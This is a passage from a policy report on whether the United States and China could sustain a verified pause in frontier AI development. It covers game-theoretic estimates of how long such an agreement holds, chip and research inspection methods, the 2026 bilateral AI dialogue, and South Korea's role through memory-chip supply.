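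As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep p at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains by showing restraint instead of racing. At Gan's baseline cost, the agreement holds until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The table shows how that date changes with the cost of monitoring and the time a country needs to restart.

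| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause because too little time remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. This does not mean that cooperation fails then.

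Gan chose the countries' values and the monitoring costs to illustrate the argument, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for how much value the model should give to a country's survival or control of AI. The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. Under the scenario's own risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. During that time the follower has no retaliation to fear, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth less and ends almost immediately.

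A 32% chance of being caught may also be too low for a nervous government, because a country that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that figure to 10% would require more than three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for, even at the start.

If whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other's AI, a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7%. If the follower's programme instead continues to the end, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

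Gan's results give a reason to negotiate before the rivals become more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost an agreement could not begin. American developers now have far more compute than Chinese ones, so a pause would be easier to maintain today than after China builds enough chips of its own, although China might see that as a reason to wait.

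### Trading knowledge for restraint

A laggard may want something in return for giving up its chance to win. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. For example, the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular advances on a schedule.

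They argue that a leader could get a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge, but not by paying it. A laggard could take a single large payment and carry on racing. The leader would stop making regular payments once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

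When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. The laggard has to be close enough that the leader wants a deal. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

One proposed precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances deserve some of the credit, since a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb. Critics worry that the civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

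The same objection is stronger for AI, because research that improves a medical model may also improve a military one. Sharing that research would also give the leader in Gan's model less time to respond to cheating. The two approaches conflict because Stafford and Trager's requires the laggard to stay close, while Gan's leader benefits if catching up takes a long time. Sharing only safety research would avoid much of this conflict. Gan finds that if the laggard matched the leader's safety research under the agreement, cooperation could last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. But safety research alone may not be enough to persuade a laggard to give up the race.

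The United States is currently moving in the opposite direction by restricting China's access to chips. China also has less reason to accept restraint in exchange for American knowledge if its companies can already get much of that knowledge through distillation and published research.

### What would inspectors check?

Compute is the most practical thing to inspect, because large data centres are hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system that would limit the computing used to train a model. Countries would first move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors would then check that nobody used them for a forbidden training run, and would track new chips from the factory so that none went elsewhere. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

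Inspectors would need to act before anyone trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a country could never prove it had deleted every copy.

Better methods also weaken a limit on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer might need between 1/9 and 1/3,600 as much computing to reach the same capability. An agreement lasting several years would therefore have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research too.

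Research is much harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and permanent inspectors inside AI companies. Scher, who works at the same institute as Barnett, cites an earlier study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Inspectors could not reliably find every group of chips that small. They would have a better chance of noticing the larger experiments that show whether an idea works at full scale, or leading researchers disappearing into a secret project.

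#### Could inspections expose secrets?

A government might refuse inspections even if it intended to comply. Its AI chips may be in military data centres, and an inspector who can confirm what the chips are doing might also learn about weapons or intelligence work. Companies would worry about losing trade secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

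Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment, not the exposure of secrets. If including that exposure doubled the cost to each country, no agreement could start in the baseline example.

Some methods would reveal less. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Both sides would have to trust that system, and inspectors would have to make sure it was given all the code. Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival country confirm that they are off. This would reveal little about the work done on the chips, but their owners would lose all use of them.

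Even a strong right of inspection may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no country has ever done so, perhaps because governments fear similar demands in return. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

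### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month their presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), so the dialogue is broader than its name suggests.

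It is unclear whether officials held the formal exchange by that deadline. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

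Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The official Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for joint work to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, so either government could later dispute what it covered.

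None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. A warning about an accident could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government could use it to check whether the other had stopped a training run. The talks could still make a later agreement easier if they build trust or produce shared tests. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

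China's proposals are mainly about sharing AI. Its July 2025 plan called for cooperation on infrastructure, data, standards and safety, and Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in China. Xi returned to this theme in his July 2026 speech. These proposals would give other countries more access to AI without requiring the leading countries to slow down. They also suit China, which would get advanced chips more easily if technology moved more freely.

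### What South Korea could add or block

South Korea's main influence comes from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Barnett points out that tracking new AI chips is feasible because so few suppliers make such parts.

Their sales records could help inspectors check what countries declare. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory and the three companies sell eight million stacks in a year. Chipmakers could then build at most a million AI chips from that year's supply. If countries declared only 700,000, inspectors would have to find out whether the remaining memory was in storage, in other products or in undeclared chips. The records would not show how the chips were used, and they would miss memory from new Chinese suppliers.

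South Korea could also block such a system by refusing to share its companies' customer data. It has a financial reason to be cautious, since taxes from the chip boom pay for much of its AI plan. Gan's pause lets countries keep buying chips, but faster growth in compute shortens the agreement. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. Negotiators would have good reason to limit chip sales, which would hurt South Korea more than most countries.

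A pause by only the United States and China would also leave South Korea free to continue. The 10,000 GPUs it plans to buy in 2027 are at the lower end of what Barnett says a frontier model may require. South Korea is unlikely to overtake either country with them, but a long pause would give it time to catch up. Beijing might also suspect Washington of continuing its own work through an ally.

South Korea has experience bringing the two sides together. In May 2024 it co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul with Britain, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, Naver and China's Zhipu AI, made safety commitments. They promised to define unacceptable risks in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. But the promises were voluntary, each company set its own limits, and China's government did not sign the ministers' statement.

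South Korea could host technical talks on counting chips or testing models, because it has relevant expertise and less at stake than the United States or China. It would be less convincing as a neutral inspector because it is an American ally, so China would probably want its own inspectors or an international body with staff from both sides.

### The case against slowing down

Critics of a slowdown can object first that a country might cheat. A secret AI project needs fewer distinctive materials than a nuclear programme, and countries would rely on inspection methods that nobody has tried at this scale. Violations may also be harder to hide in an open society than in a closed one, so the same rules could restrain the United States more than China.

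A long pause would also delay benefits such as new medicines and economic growth. Gan's example leaves out most of these losses and gives pausing a cost of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for development. If lost benefits raised the cost of pausing to 0.5, each country would gain less from cooperation and be more tempted to cheat. No agreement could then begin at the baseline monitoring cost. A narrower pause would preserve more of these benefits, because people could keep using existing models while developers stopped training more powerful ones.

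If the leader is also the more careful country, slowing it down could give a careless rival time to catch up. Gan finds that some domestic safety rules have this effect when the follower keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader's AI safer, but it slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

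This is a good argument against some one-sided slowdowns, but it is weaker against a joint pause, when the follower stops too. It also depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. That difference is hard to establish for the United States and China. American companies publish more safety research, but their models also caused several of the serious incidents of 2026.

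Rendall and colleagues add that, even if the leading state is careful, a state that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, or let AI make military decisions faster than people can check them. Training models more carefully would not remove that danger, and might not reassure the rival.
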